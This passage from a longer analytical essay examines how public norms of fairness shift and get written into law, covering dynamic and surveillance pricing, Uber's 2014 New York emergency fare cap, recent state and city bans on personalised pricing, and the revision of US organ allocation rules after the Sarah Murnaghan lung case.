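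A Brazilian study also complicates the link between familiarity and acceptance. Fernandes, Sancovschi and Gomes (2017), in *Percepções sobre a Justiça do Yield Management*, put Kimes's scenarios to university students. The students were more accepting of yield management than either group of American guests, even though it was not widespread in Brazilian hotels. They may have known it from buying airline tickets, or students may be more tolerant than hotel guests.

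### Practices that people still resent

*Does everyone have a price?* (2025) provides stronger evidence that familiarity alone does not make a pricing practice acceptable. In November 2016, a representative sample of 1,202 Dutch adults rated 15 pricing practices on a seven-point scale. Each practice's score was the share who found it acceptable (the top two points) minus the share who found it unacceptable (the bottom two). Supermarket discounts for loyalty-card holders scored +32%. Raising air fares when a flight is nearly full scored −56%, and charging more for holiday cottages during school holidays scored −25%, although both practices are decades old.

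This doesn't necessarily contradict Kimes. Her travellers could get the lower price by booking early, but a passenger who needs one of the last seats can't. The Dutch researchers consider whether people object most when they feel captive, which would also explain the dislike of airport food prices (−58%). But it doesn't explain why respondents also rejected higher supermarket prices in a street with high rents, where shoppers could easily walk to another store.

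Hotel pricing also remains controversial. *Consumer perception of price fairness and dynamic pricing* (2022) tracked the rates of 1,100 Italian hotels on Booking.com in 2018 and estimated perceived fairness from guests' reviews. Hotels whose rates varied more scored lower on perceived fairness. Guests tolerated changes during the booking period better than differences between weeks or types of room. The study compares hotels rather than following guests, so other differences between the hotels might explain part of the result.

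Familiarity seems to help most when a seller advertises a practice and customers can use it to their advantage. People can also learn to expect a price without coming to think it fair, and may keep paying it because they have no good alternative.

### A model of norm drift

Norm drift is a gradual change in what counts as fair that nobody has decided on or answers for. A simple model with invented numbers shows how a pricing algorithm could cause it. Suppose that the public's reference price, here called the norm, starts at 100. People protest only if a price is more than 10 above the norm, so the algorithm always charges exactly 10 above it. After each round, the norm moves halfway to the price that people have just paid:

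new norm = old norm + ½ × (price − old norm)

| Round | Norm before | Price | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| 2 | 105 | 115 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 120 | 115 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 145 | 155 | 150 |

The norm rises by 5 each round and reaches 150 after ten rounds, and none of the prices draws a protest. A price of 155 in the first round would have caused an outcry.

Now suppose that a regulator sets the reference at 100, independently of the algorithm's past prices, and lets the algorithm charge up to 10 more. The highest price it can charge is 110 in round one and still 110 in round ten, however much people have got used to paying. The regulator could raise the reference for other reasons, such as to 108 if the seller's costs rose by 8, as dual entitlement would suggest.

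The model probably makes drift look easier than it is, because nothing in it pulls the norm back. Suppose people partly remember the old price, so that in each round the norm also falls back by a tenth of its distance from 100. It then reaches only about 133 after ten rounds and never passes 150. The resentment of airline fares in the Dutch survey suggests that some standards don't change at all with repeated exposure.

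In the model, silence also counts as acceptance. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a grocery chain that charges 5% more in a town where it has no competitors, and 76% of respondents called this unfair. Increases of 10% and 15% got similar answers. Few people would protest over 5% on their groceries, so a seller could keep its increases small enough to avoid protest even though most customers disapproved.

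Drift can also favour buyers. If hotels cut their rates in the low season, guests may come to expect the lower rate and resent the usual one. In the model of Korth and Napel (2009), prices can stick at very different reference levels in otherwise identical markets. People in two cities with the same costs and demand could therefore disagree about what fare is fair only because the cities' histories differ.

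### When an algorithm follows itself

The price of 155 in the tenth round consists of 100 from the original norm, 10 from the margin that people tolerate, and 45 from the algorithm's own earlier prices. A company could truthfully say that it had respected the public's sense of fairness in every round, even though its own pricing had done much to shape that sense by the tenth.

This circularity weakens the case for treating public norms as evidence of what is fair, because that case assumes people judge independently. If people accept a price because the algorithm has accustomed them to it, their acceptance is little evidence that the price is fair. A norm also limits an algorithm less if people revise the norm whenever the algorithm conflicts with it. Allocation algorithms could create the same problem, since people who are used to a system that sets priority by waiting time might come to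 think that whoever has waited longest deserves to go first.

A defender of pricing algorithms could reply that every institution shapes the norms people judge it by. Courts influence ideas of justice, and shops have always influenced ideas of a fair price. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, note that the department store J.C. Penney, founded in 1902, offered fixed prices when haggling was standard. Shoppers angry that a neighbour paid less for the same eggs are relying on a norm that retailers helped to create.

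The reply is right that influence alone is not an objection. If it were, we would have to dismiss every public norm, including the ones critics use against algorithms. But the public can notice and resist some kinds of influence more easily than others, and pricing algorithms differ from most older institutions in several ways.

Algorithms could speed up changes in what people consider fair. Hospitality Technology's *Can direct hotel room pricing policy explanations strengthen guest loyalty* reports that frequent travellers came to accept variable room rates gradually, largely during the 1990s, so people had years to argue about the practice. Novak's *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (2026) reports that electronic shelf labels can now change a shop's prices in a split second. If people adapt a little with each price they see, ten rounds of adaptation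 could take ten days instead of ten years. If adaptation simply takes time, faster price changes will not speed it up. The studies described here don't show which is true. Dolata and Schwabe worry that an algorithm may alter ideas of fairness before anyone has found and repaired its flaws.

Scale matters more. Suppose in the model that the norm moves halfway to the average of all the prices people see, and that every other seller stays at 100. A seller that sets a tenth of those prices can lift the norm only to about 101. One that sets half of them can lift it to 110, and one that sets nine-tenths can eventually lift it to 190. Competitors' prices are therefore an independent reference only while competitors don't follow the same norm. If every company charges as much as the public will tolerate, together they have the same effect as a monopoly.

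The owner of a pricing algorithm also gains when the price that customers consider fair rises. Herz and Taubinsky point out that a high price today can make customers more willing to pay a high price later. Kimes advised hotels that they could avoid angering customers by raising the full rate, from which most guests get a discount, and by educating guests until variable pricing seemed normal. Shopkeepers have always had the same incentive. Judges and transplant committees can also shape norms, but they normally don't profit from the change.

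Hidden experiments are the clearest departure from the past. A customer who haggled knew that the price was negotiable. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an early online case in which Amazon customers discovered that DVD prices fell when they deleted their cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a visitor. Amazon said that it had been testing prices and refunded the affected customers. Instacart's shoppers didn't know about its tests until volunteers compared their screens. Such tests let a company learn how much each group will tolerate, and customers can't object to them without knowing that they exist.

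Human managers could do all of these things, and some did. Kimes was writing about hotels long before AI pricing became a concern. This rebuts the claim that algorithms are unique, but it doesn't excuse a dominant company that secretly changes a norm and then cites that norm in its defence.

### Learning or getting used to it

People may come to accept a practice because they have learned something about it. Riders who hated surge pricing, for example, might discover that it brings out more drivers. Or people may only have stopped noticing the practice, which gives no reason to think it fair. The responders in Herz and Taubinsky's experiments are a clear case of such habituation. Playing in a first market changed which splits they would accept in a second game, although they had learned nothing from it about what a fair split there would be.

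One way to tell the difference is to give the relevant facts to people who have never lived with the practice. With invented figures for the share who call surge pricing fair, the results might look like this:

| Group | If acceptance comes from learning | If it comes from habituation |
|---|---|---|
| New to surge pricing, told nothing | 30% | 30% |
| New to surge pricing, told how it affects the supply of drivers | 50% | 30% |
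| Used to surge pricing, told nothing | 50% | 50% |

If information alone brings newcomers to the same view as experienced riders, the experienced riders probably changed their minds for a reason. Elias and colleagues found that drawing people's attention to the trade-offs behind price increases can change their views. The test is not conclusive, because experience can teach things that a written explanation cannot, such as what it is like to wait an hour in the rain for a cheaper car.

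A second test is to change the facts that are supposed to justify the practice. Riders who accept surge pricing because it attracts drivers should object to it on a night when no more drivers can come. If they accept it just as readily then, that reason probably isn't what persuades them. In a similar question in the Dutch survey, respondents disliked higher umbrella prices on rainy days about equally whether the seller had plenty left (−47%) or was almost sold out (−44%), so scarcity had little effect on their judgement.

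If people have come to accept a rule through learning, they should still accept it after being told how it works and who gains from it. In Groundwork Collaborative's poll, many voters stopped supporting personalised discounts once this was explained.

The older norm deserves the same tests. People may object to a $20 shovel only because shovels used to cost $15. If so, their resentment is as much a product of habit as later acceptance would be.

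The first of these tests needs people who have not yet lived with the algorithm's prices, and few may remain once a dominant platform operates everywhere. A company or regulator that wants to know later why opinion changed should therefore record people's opinions and reasons before the new rule takes effect.

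## Turning a public norm into law

A written rule can keep a standard of fairness steady while prices and people's sense of what is normal change, but how steady depends on what the rule compares prices with. New York's 2014 agreement with Uber based its limit on emergency fares on Uber's own earlier fares, so the limit could rise as those fares did. The newer laws against surveillance pricing compare what different customers pay, and mostly do not limit the general level of prices.

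### From storm fares to a formula

By 2014, complaints about Uber's fares went well beyond Hurricane Sandy. The International Business Times described customers' fury at bills of up to eight times the usual price. It also reported on an investigation into claims that Uber gouged riders in bad weather, on holidays and at other busy times.

Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, already had a law to apply. The state introduced it in the winter of 1978–79 in response to rising oil prices, according to City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. During an "abnormal disruption of the market", the law bars anyone who helps supply an essential good or service from charging an "unconscionably excessive" price. Washington Examiner's *Uber settles with New York AG, will comply with price gouging law* (2014) lists storms, wars, power failures, strikes, civil disorder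 and local emergencies among the causes of such a disruption.

The difficulty was deciding what "excessive" meant for a fare that kept changing. An official can compare a heating oil dealer's prices before and after a shortage begins. Uber had no single "before" price, because even on an ordinary Friday its fares might be normal at noon and triple at midnight.

The agreement solved this with a formula. According to Mondaq's *State AGs In The News* (2014), Uber would keep its fares within the range it had charged in the 60 days before a disruption, leaving out "the three highest prices charged on different days". A shorter version in Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014) omits "on different days", and the omission can change the result.

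Suppose that Uber's fares on its four most expensive days in the period peaked at 4.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8 times the ordinary fare. Excluding the three highest daily peaks leaves a cap of 2.8, so a trip that ordinarily costs $20 could cost up to $56. Now suppose that fares on the most expensive day also reached 4.0 and 3.9 times the ordinary fare. A formula that excluded the three highest prices regardless of day would exclude only prices from that day. The cap would then be 3.6, and the same trip could cost up to $72.

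Uber capped New York fares at 2.8 times the ordinary level for the snowstorm of January 2015 and at 3.5 times for the one in January 2016. The cap on a normally $20 trip rose from $56 to $70. Under the formula, higher peak fares on at least four days in the previous two months would have been enough to raise the cap, without anyone deciding that rides in a snowstorm should cost more.

The main weakness of using a company's own past prices as the reference is that a company that often charges steep surges gets a higher emergency cap than one that rarely does. This builds a form of norm drift into the rule. Capping fares at a fixed multiple, such as twice the ordinary fare, would avoid the problem, but someone would have to choose the multiple and defend it. With the formula, both sides avoided that argument and relied on prices that people had paid on ordinary busy nights, when they were less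 desperate for a ride than they would be in a disaster.

The cap did not apply to ordinary surge pricing, so fares could still double or triple on New Year's Eve (Benjamin Snyder, *Emergency in New York?*, 2014). Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said the policy balanced the availability of rides against "community expectations of affordability during disasters". Uber thus publicly accepted that riders held a norm about emergencies, whether or not the company shared it.

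Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that the agreement took effect immediately and ran for three years. Unless the parties renewed it, it expired in July 2017, nearly five years before the Brooklyn subway shooting. Uber therefore had weaker legal reasons to cap fares that morning than the agreement alone would suggest. The state's law against price gouging still applied, but it contained no formula, and Uber had set its emergency policy itself.

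### What surge pricing and caps do to rides

A cap of 2.8 has no effect unless fares would otherwise have gone higher. When they would have, the effect depends on how drivers and riders would have responded to the higher fares. If more drivers would have come out, or drivers would have moved to busy areas, the cap reduces the number of rides in the city. If instead some riders would have decided not to travel, the cap mainly changes who gets a ride.

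*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) compares two nights in New York. On the first, a sold-out concert ended at Madison Square Garden while surge pricing was working. About four times the usual number of people opened the app, and the number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. Nearly every request led to a ride, and waits barely changed. On the second night, New Year's Eve, a technical fault switched off surge pricing for 26 minutes. The share of requests that led to a ride fell below a quarter, and waits grew longer.

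The contrast comes from only two nights, and Uber employees helped write the study. Drivers also know when concerts end, so some might have come without the higher fares. The fault on New Year's Eve lasted 26 minutes, so few drivers could have started or stopped work because of it. The collapse in service is therefore better evidence of what happens when nothing holds back demand than of how many drivers a high fare attracts.

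Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), who had no access to Uber's records, found a weaker effect on supply. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, they ran 43 copies of the rider app in Manhattan and San Francisco for four weeks and tracked the cars shown on screen. Surge pricing sharply reduced demand but increased the supply of cars only slightly. That partly supports the critics in Brooklyn who said high fares mostly ration rides. But the study measured short-term responses, and drivers who expect surges on Friday nights may plan to work then.

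Low fares can also waste drivers' time. When too many people request rides, the app runs out of nearby drivers and sends others from far away. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl call this a "wild goose chase". If an average trip takes 15 minutes, a driver who needs 5 minutes to reach each rider can complete three trips an hour. A driver who needs 25 minutes can complete only one and a half, so the city gets half as many rides from the same number of drivers.

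The best evidence on who gains and loses is Juan Camilo Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, which uses Uber's data from Houston to estimate what would have happened without surges. Compared with uniform pricing, surge pricing benefited riders by about 3.6% of what they spent on fares. Drivers lost about 1%, and Uber's current profits fell by about half a percent. Riders at every income level gained on average, which seriously challenges the idea that surge pricing generally helps wealthy riders at the expense of poor ones.

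None of these studies provides much evidence about the effects of a cap during a flood or a shooting. Riders may have to travel whatever the fare, and drivers may be unable or unwilling to reach them. The fewer extra drivers higher fares would attract, the fewer rides a cap would prevent. A cap would still leave some people waiting, because the available rides would go to whoever requested one at the right moment or lived near a free car, not necessarily to those who needed rides most.

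A company can reduce this drawback by separating what riders pay from what drivers earn. In an emergency, it could charge at most $40 for a ride that normally costs $20, pay the driver as if the fare were $60, and cover the difference itself. As press reports describe it, the agreement required nothing like this.

### Laws on surveillance pricing

An emergency cap limits how high a price can go, while laws on surveillance pricing limit the data sellers can use to set it. Under these laws, a seller may charge $4 or $8 for coffee, but may not use the buyer's personal data to choose between them.

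New York State began by requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, companies that use personal data to set a customer's price by algorithm have generally had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A company that shows the notice can keep using the data, so the law helps only customers who read the notice and can shop elsewhere.

Maryland went further and banned the practice for groceries. Governor Wes Moore signed the law on 28 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to Hunton's *Maryland Enacts First of Its Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). Under the law, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery companies may not use personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax. They also may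 not use data about protected characteristics to deny a customer an advantage that others receive. This second rule covers other goods and services as well as food.

Maryland's long list of exemptions includes loyalty programmes, promotional offers, subscriptions, and price differences that reflect delivery costs or local supply and demand. A seller may also offer a special price to a customer who agrees to provide personal data in exchange. That last exemption could be large if customers routinely click "agree" without reading the terms.

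Connecticut was the second state to pass a ban. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a third on 23 July. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) called it one of the strongest in the country. New Jersey also banned electronic shelf labels and lets consumers sue, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*.

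Seattle's council voted 7 to 2 in September to approve a ban for grocery retailers (KIRO 7, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*, 2026), and it became law in October. In August, before the final amendments, the bill covered grocers with at least 20 shops worldwide, larger retailers that also sell groceries, and delivery services. That version allowed discounts for students and the elderly, manufacturers' coupons, and loyalty offers based on past purchases if customers had joined the programme and the seller disclosed the criteria. The sponsor had dropped a ban on electronic shelf labels after grocery workers said the labels made their jobs easier.

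New York City's bill is much broader because it covers businesses of every kind. The council passed it on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) describes a ban on using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. The bill exempts certain regulated activities and "bona fide" discounts. The council says these discounts include loyalty programmes and two-for-one offers, provided they are legitimate and transparent. In mid-November the bill was awaiting the signature of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports it.

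The state legislature had passed its own ban in June, but on 19 November Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it, according to Clark (2026) in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. A day earlier, the Business Council of New York State had launched a six-figure campaign against both the state and city bills. It argued that the state bill's wording would prevent companies from offering some customers discounts based on their data. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, rejected that reading. Supporters worry that Hochul could sign the bill but weaken its language, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

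The Federal Trade Commission cannot go as far as the states. In the policy it proposed in August, it acknowledged that Congress has not authorised it to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, as InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) notes. Its proposal therefore focuses on companies that hide the practice. The commission's October orders to nine companies only require them to provide information, including whether personal data affects what workers earn.

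Applying three of these measures to the same practices brings out the differences:

| Practice | Maryland's law | New York City's bill | The FTC's proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large supermarket raises one shopper's milk price because of her browsing history | Forbidden | Forbidden | Potentially illegal if not clearly disclosed |
| An electronics shop does the same with a television | Generally allowed | Forbidden | Potentially illegal if not clearly disclosed |
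| A ride-hailing company charges everyone in an area the same surge | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A delivery app assigns grocery prices at random | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A supermarket gives loyalty members discounts based on past purchases | Allowed | Allowed if legitimate and transparent | Potentially illegal if not clearly disclosed |

The fourth row matches Instacart's description of its own price tests, which helped to start the campaign for these laws.

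### Who gains from personalised prices?

Supporters of the bans argue that personal data gives sellers too much power. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told New York City's council that companies can now charge each customer the highest price an algorithm predicts that customer will pay. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers are losing the advantage they had when sellers set prices without knowing who was buying.

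Industry groups reply that personal data also lowers prices. Uber's spokesperson Josh Gold said New York City's ban would make it harder for small restaurants with limited marketing budgets to reach customers (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). Uber Eats lets restaurants target discounts using people's searches and earlier orders. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said the bill would not affect discounts. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, argued that the bill's definition could cover everyday discounts and that different rules in every city would cause confusion.

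The economic case for personalised prices is strongest when a single price would exclude poorer buyers. Suppose a bag of coffee costs a shop $2, and a richer shopper would pay up to $9 for it and a poorer one up to $5. If the shop must charge both the same price, it makes the most money by charging $9 and selling only to the richer shopper, for a profit of $7. At $5 it would sell two bags but make only $6. With personal prices, it could still charge the richer shopper $9 and offer the poorer one a bag for $4. The shop's profit rises to $9, the poorer shopper gets coffee for less than it is worth to her, and the richer one is no worse off.

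A small change in the numbers removes the benefit to shoppers. If the poorer shopper would pay up to $7, the most profitable single price is $7, and both shoppers buy coffee. Personal prices of $9 and $7 then raise the shop's profit from $10 to $12, and the richer shopper pays the extra $2.

Willingness to pay is also a poor guide to wealth. A rich shopper with a car may refuse a high price because she can drive to another shop, while a poor one without a car has to accept it. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a major ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If that is true, the algorithm was responding to desperation, and poorer riders may well have fewer alternatives.

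An experiment offers some support to both sides. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) used data from price tests at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service, to estimate that personalised prices would raise the company's profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but the rest would lose more than this majority gained, leaving customers worse off overall. The customers were businesses advertising jobs, so the proportions could be quite different for families buying food.

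Industry groups in Seattle suggested a compromise under which sellers could use personal data to lower prices but not to raise them. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told GeekWire that this would encourage retailers to inflate their list prices and offer personal discounts. Suppose a grocer wants to charge one shopper $6 for coffee and another $4. The compromise would stop it from listing the coffee at $4 and raising the first shopper's price to $6, but it could charge the same two prices by listing the coffee at $6 and sending the second shopper a $2 coupon.

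That problem affects every law that exempts discounts, including the ones now in force. A strict exemption that allowed personal discounts only for loyalty programme members would also exclude customers who couldn't afford to join. DoorDash's membership costs $10 a month, according to GeekWire. Seattle council staff found it difficult to tell whether limits on personalised discounts would raise or lower what consumers pay overall. Maritza Rivera, one of the two council members who opposed the ordinance, said in a Seattle City Council statement that it could raise grocery prices.

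A group funded by Kroger and Albertsons told Seattle residents that the ordinance put their loyalty rewards "on the chopping block", although the bill explicitly protected loyalty programmes.

### How common is the practice?

Lawmakers have acted without knowing how many companies use personal data to set prices. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, said in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that the practice was not widespread among mainstream retailers but was becoming more common. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* says it is unclear how widely grocery stores have adopted the practice. Many companies suspected of it deny it.

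In 2024 the FTC ordered eight firms that advertised tools for targeting prices, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to explain their services. Its staff found that such firms could use details as small as mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts, and that grocery stores were among the businesses using the firms' data. These findings show that the tools exist and have customers, but not how often shoppers pay different prices because of them.

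Individual cases are more concrete but easy to misreport. New York City's council cited a television whose price in Target's app differed by $100 between the shop and its car park. Kim reports that it cost $599 in the car park and $499 inside. Smalley writes that a related lawsuit, which Target settled for $5 million in 2022, alleged the opposite, that prices were lower in the car park. Both versions involve location data but suggest different motives. Target might charge less outside to attract shoppers who could still go elsewhere, or less inside to reward people for coming.

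Digital coupons are the best-documented form of personalised pricing in supermarkets. GeekWire reports that Kroger and Albertsons send individual coupons to members of their loyalty programmes, and that nobody has yet shown that electronic shelf labels display different list prices to different people. A ban that exempts loyalty discounts may therefore leave the most common practice in place and prohibit one that is still rare.

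Acting early could be a sensible precaution. Alexis Mercedes Rinck, who sponsored Seattle's ordinance, said the city wanted to act before the practice took hold. Early laws can also keep customers from getting used to a practice before anyone has debated it. However, legislators who act early have to guess what companies will do, and their definitions may not fit what happens later.

### What a law adds, and what it costs

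A company can bring back a practice it dropped after complaints, but it can't repeal a law. Voters can also remove the people who make laws. Schneiderman's agreement had less of this authority than New York City's bill has. The legislature had banned excessive prices without saying how to calculate the limit, and Schneiderman, an elected official, then settled the formula with the company without a vote by riders.

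An election result does not prove that the public supports a particular rule. The attorney general's office defended the state bill by saying that voters had just delivered "a mandate for affordability". Many of those voters may never have heard of surveillance pricing, and someone who wants cheaper groceries could reasonably oppose a law that might reduce discounts.

With a law, people can also know in advance what to expect. Under the 2014 formula, Uber could work out its emergency cap before a storm. Riders could have done the same only if Uber had published its daily peaks. A ban on surveillance pricing gives customers a simpler assurance, but they still can't see the data behind a price, so they need someone to check that companies comply.

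Enforcement is the weakest part of the bans so far. Suppose a company gains 50 cents each time it illegally personalises a price and risks a $1,000 fine. Breaking the law pays if the chance of a fine is less than 1 in 2,000, and a shopper who sees only her own price is unlikely to report anything. Maryland allows larger fines, up to $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for a repeat violation. But the attorney general must first give a company 45 days to correct the problem, and a company that does so faces no enforcement action, so it could break the law until someone caught it and then stop without paying a fine.

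Maryland's law does not let shoppers sue over violations, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the attorney general's office. The office said it needed one more lawyer and one technologist, at a cost of about $325,000 a year. The state's budget analysts were not convinced there would be enough complaints to justify the posts, but shoppers rarely complain about violations they cannot see.

Seattle's August bill, by contrast, required shops to keep records of prices and discounts for three years and allowed both the city attorney and consumers to sue, with penalties of up to $3,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. Council staff warned that the city attorney's office might lack the capacity to analyse so much data, but the office disagreed. Gedye argued that private lawsuits would make companies take the law more seriously. Drew Ambrogi of Chamber of Progress, a technology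 industry group, expected them to scare companies out of offering lawful discounts. Both effects are plausible, and clear definitions would preserve more of the pressure to comply while discouraging fewer lawful discounts.

Legislation is also slow. About 20 months passed between Hurricane Sandy and Schneiderman's agreement, while Uber capped fares in Brooklyn within hours. Maryland's law took about nine months from proposal to enforcement, which is quick for a legislature. Seattle planned a one-year phase-in. Once a rule exists, a company can apply it immediately, so the delay matters most for practices that nobody anticipated.

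Definitions cause trouble even when lawmakers have plenty of time. Maryland's law uses "dynamic pricing" to mean a personalised price, not one that moves with demand. Its ban covers a shop of 15,000 square feet but not one of 14,900. The bans also don't address the broader objection, common among Instacart users, to different prices of any kind. To turn that norm into law, legislators would have to require one price for everyone buying the same item from the same shop at the same time. They would then need exceptions for student discounts, coupons and honest mistakes, and each exception would give companies another way to charge people different prices.

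## How organ allocation rules are revised

Congress has left the formula for deciding which patient gets a donated organ to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include transplant hospitals and the organisations that recover organs. The National Organ Transplant Act requires the network to set medical criteria for allocation and to let the public comment on them.

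Two of the network's revisions came about very differently. In June 2013, it gave young children better access to adult lungs, five days after a federal judge intervened for a ten-year-old girl. In January 2023, it began restoring waiting time to Black kidney patients whose test results had overstated their kidney function.

### From an idea to a rule

OPTN's *10-Step Policy Development Process* describes the normal route. Anyone in the transplant community can suggest a change. An OPTN committee defines the problem and looks for evidence of it before considering solutions. If two oversight committees approve the project, the original committee drafts a proposal, often with statistical modelling from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data. The drafting committee may also consult the committees on ethics, children or minority patients.

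The network then collects public comment on its website, at meetings, from its other committees, and from patient and professional groups. The sponsoring committee revises the proposal, and must hold a second round of comment if the changes go well beyond the original. According to OPTN's *Policy development*, the board of directors votes on proposals twice a year and sends back those it rejects. After the board approves a proposal, staff update the computer system, hospitals carry out the rule, and researchers check its effects.

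Federal regulations limit what the board can adopt, however popular a proposal is. Allocation rules must rest on sound medical judgement, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants and promote access. They cannot favour patients because of where they live unless one of these aims requires it.

A 2025 proposal shows how a committee weighs comments. The Minority Affairs Committee wanted hospitals to tell all kidney patients registered since January 2024 whether they had qualified for extra waiting time. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports 228 responses at regional meetings, with average support of 4 out of 5, and 24 comments on the website. Five other committees responded, and all but the one representing patients objected to contacting people retrospectively. The Minority Affairs Committee kept the requirement because it thought patients'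 understanding mattered more than the extra work, but it gave hospitals a year to comply. According to Poff, the number of comments is a factor but does not decide the outcome.

The network may also adopt a rule before seeking public comment when a law is about to change, when there is an urgent risk to public health or patient safety, or when a new technology affects allocation. An emergency rule must expire within 12 months, and public comment must follow within six. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2026), the federal agency that oversees the network, described a recent case in its May update. The board had changed the weights in the score that ranks lung patients so that donated lungs would travel shorter distances. The new weights were already in force while the public could still comment on a broader update to the lung policy.

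Patients have found it hard to take part in the normal procedure. The contractor Maximus reviewed it for the government, and its *Mapping Report* (2025) identified problems with transparency, speed, data and the documentation of criteria, and concluded that patients and families needed training and support to engage effectively. The government has since reorganised the system. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, used to run the network's operations, but HRSA reports that UNOS's contract ended in December 2025. In July 2026 the agency awarded a new contract to support the committees.

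### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

In the spring of 2013, ten-year-old Sarah Murnaghan was dying of cystic fibrosis at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and needed new lungs. In late May, OPTN reported that nearly 1,700 people were waiting for lungs, 30 of them aged ten or younger.

The network ranked patients aged 12 and over by the Lung Allocation Score, which favoured those who were very ill and likely to survive a transplant. Because younger children had different diagnoses and the score measured their urgency poorly, the network sorted them into two levels of urgency and then ranked them by waiting time. They had priority for lungs from donors under 12, but hospitals could offer them an adult's lungs only after suitable older patients had been considered. Age was a rough substitute for size and diagnosis. It worked badly for children big enough for larger lungs, and hospitals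 could not request an exception.

Sarah's parents took her story to the national media, and members of Congress took up the cause. An online petition drew more than 370,000 signatures. On 5 June, after an emergency hearing, Judge Michael Baylson ordered the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to suspend the rule temporarily. Henderson and Chevinsky (2014), in *Medical Ethics and the Media*, write that the coverage made her a symbol, a blameless girl who might have belonged to any family. The public furor, as McCarthy (2013) called it in *US transplant group makes it easier for children to get lungs*, also involved a second child with cystic fibrosis, 11-year-old Javier Acosta of New York.

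On 10 June 2013, the network's Executive Committee created a temporary exception to the lung allocation rules without prior public comment. *Summary of actions taken at June 10, 2013, OPTN/UNOS Executive Committee Meeting* (Alcorn, 2013) describes the procedure. A hospital could ask a national review board to treat a child under 12 as an adolescent, and the board had seven days to decide. If it agreed, the child received a second entry on the waiting list with a false date of birth, so that the software would rank the child by the Lung Allocation Score. The child also kept the original entry and its priority for children's lungs.

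Sarah received a lung transplant on 12 June. Those lungs failed, but a second set, from an adult donor, succeeded. A year later she was breathing without assistance.

### Was the rule unfair to children?

The family's lawyers told the court that 62% of children under 12 on the active waiting list had died in 2011, against 26% of older patients, which seemed to show a serious injustice. The registry's researchers, Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues (2014), re-examined the data in *The Equitable Allocation of Deceased Donor Lungs for Transplant in Children*. They found that both percentages came from a faulty calculation, which divided a whole year's deaths by the number of people on the list on one day.

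Suppose 5 children are on a list on 31 December and 20 more join during the next year. If 5 of them die, the faulty method gives a death rate of 100%, although 20 of the 25 children survived.

Snyder and colleagues instead divided deaths by the total time patients spent on the active list. Children under 12 still died at a higher rate than older patients, but children aged 5 or younger accounted for the whole difference. The researchers found no consistent excess among children aged 6 to 11, Sarah's age group. In 2011, children under 12 also received transplants at a higher rate than older patients (195 against 135 per 100 years of active waiting).

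This evidence is weaker than it sounds. So few children aged 6 to 11 were waiting that their estimated risk of death swung from about an eighth of the adolescents' risk in 2006 to nearly three times that risk in 2008, and was almost double it in 2011. With estimates this erratic, the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage. Snyder and colleagues also warn that children may have joined the list earlier in their illness, since waiting time counted towards their priority. Henderson and Chevinsky cite the network's own data, which showed that children under 12 were less likely than older patients to be offered any lungs.

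The judge did not have this analysis. Snyder and colleagues submitted their paper later that month, after the rule had changed and Sarah had received her first transplant.

### The patients nobody saw

In June 2013, the network's Ethics Committee sent the Executive Committee a statement that, according to UNOS (2013), raised concerns about courts interfering with allocation because of one candidate's experience. The objection is strong because an adult's lungs that go to one patient cannot go to another. Sarah had publicity and a lawyer, while the patient who would otherwise have received her lungs was anonymous, probably never knew of the loss, and could not have argued against it in court. If campaigns and lawsuits can change a patient's rank, they favour people whose families can run a campaign or hire a lawyer over equally sick people whose families can't.

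Stuart Sweet, a transplant doctor who wrote the original lung policy, said in Relias Media's *Ethics of judicial intervention in transplant decisions* that the court had heard only one side, and that using the plaintiff's information to overturn a carefully made policy put the whole system at risk. But he said elsewhere that the case had drawn attention to children who ought to be able to request an exception.

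The two remarks are consistent. The Ethics Committee's objection applies most strongly to the court order, which helped named children. The Executive Committee's exception was fairer because it was open to any child under 12 whose hospital applied, including children whose families had never spoken to a reporter. It still did not help the adults who might wait longer.

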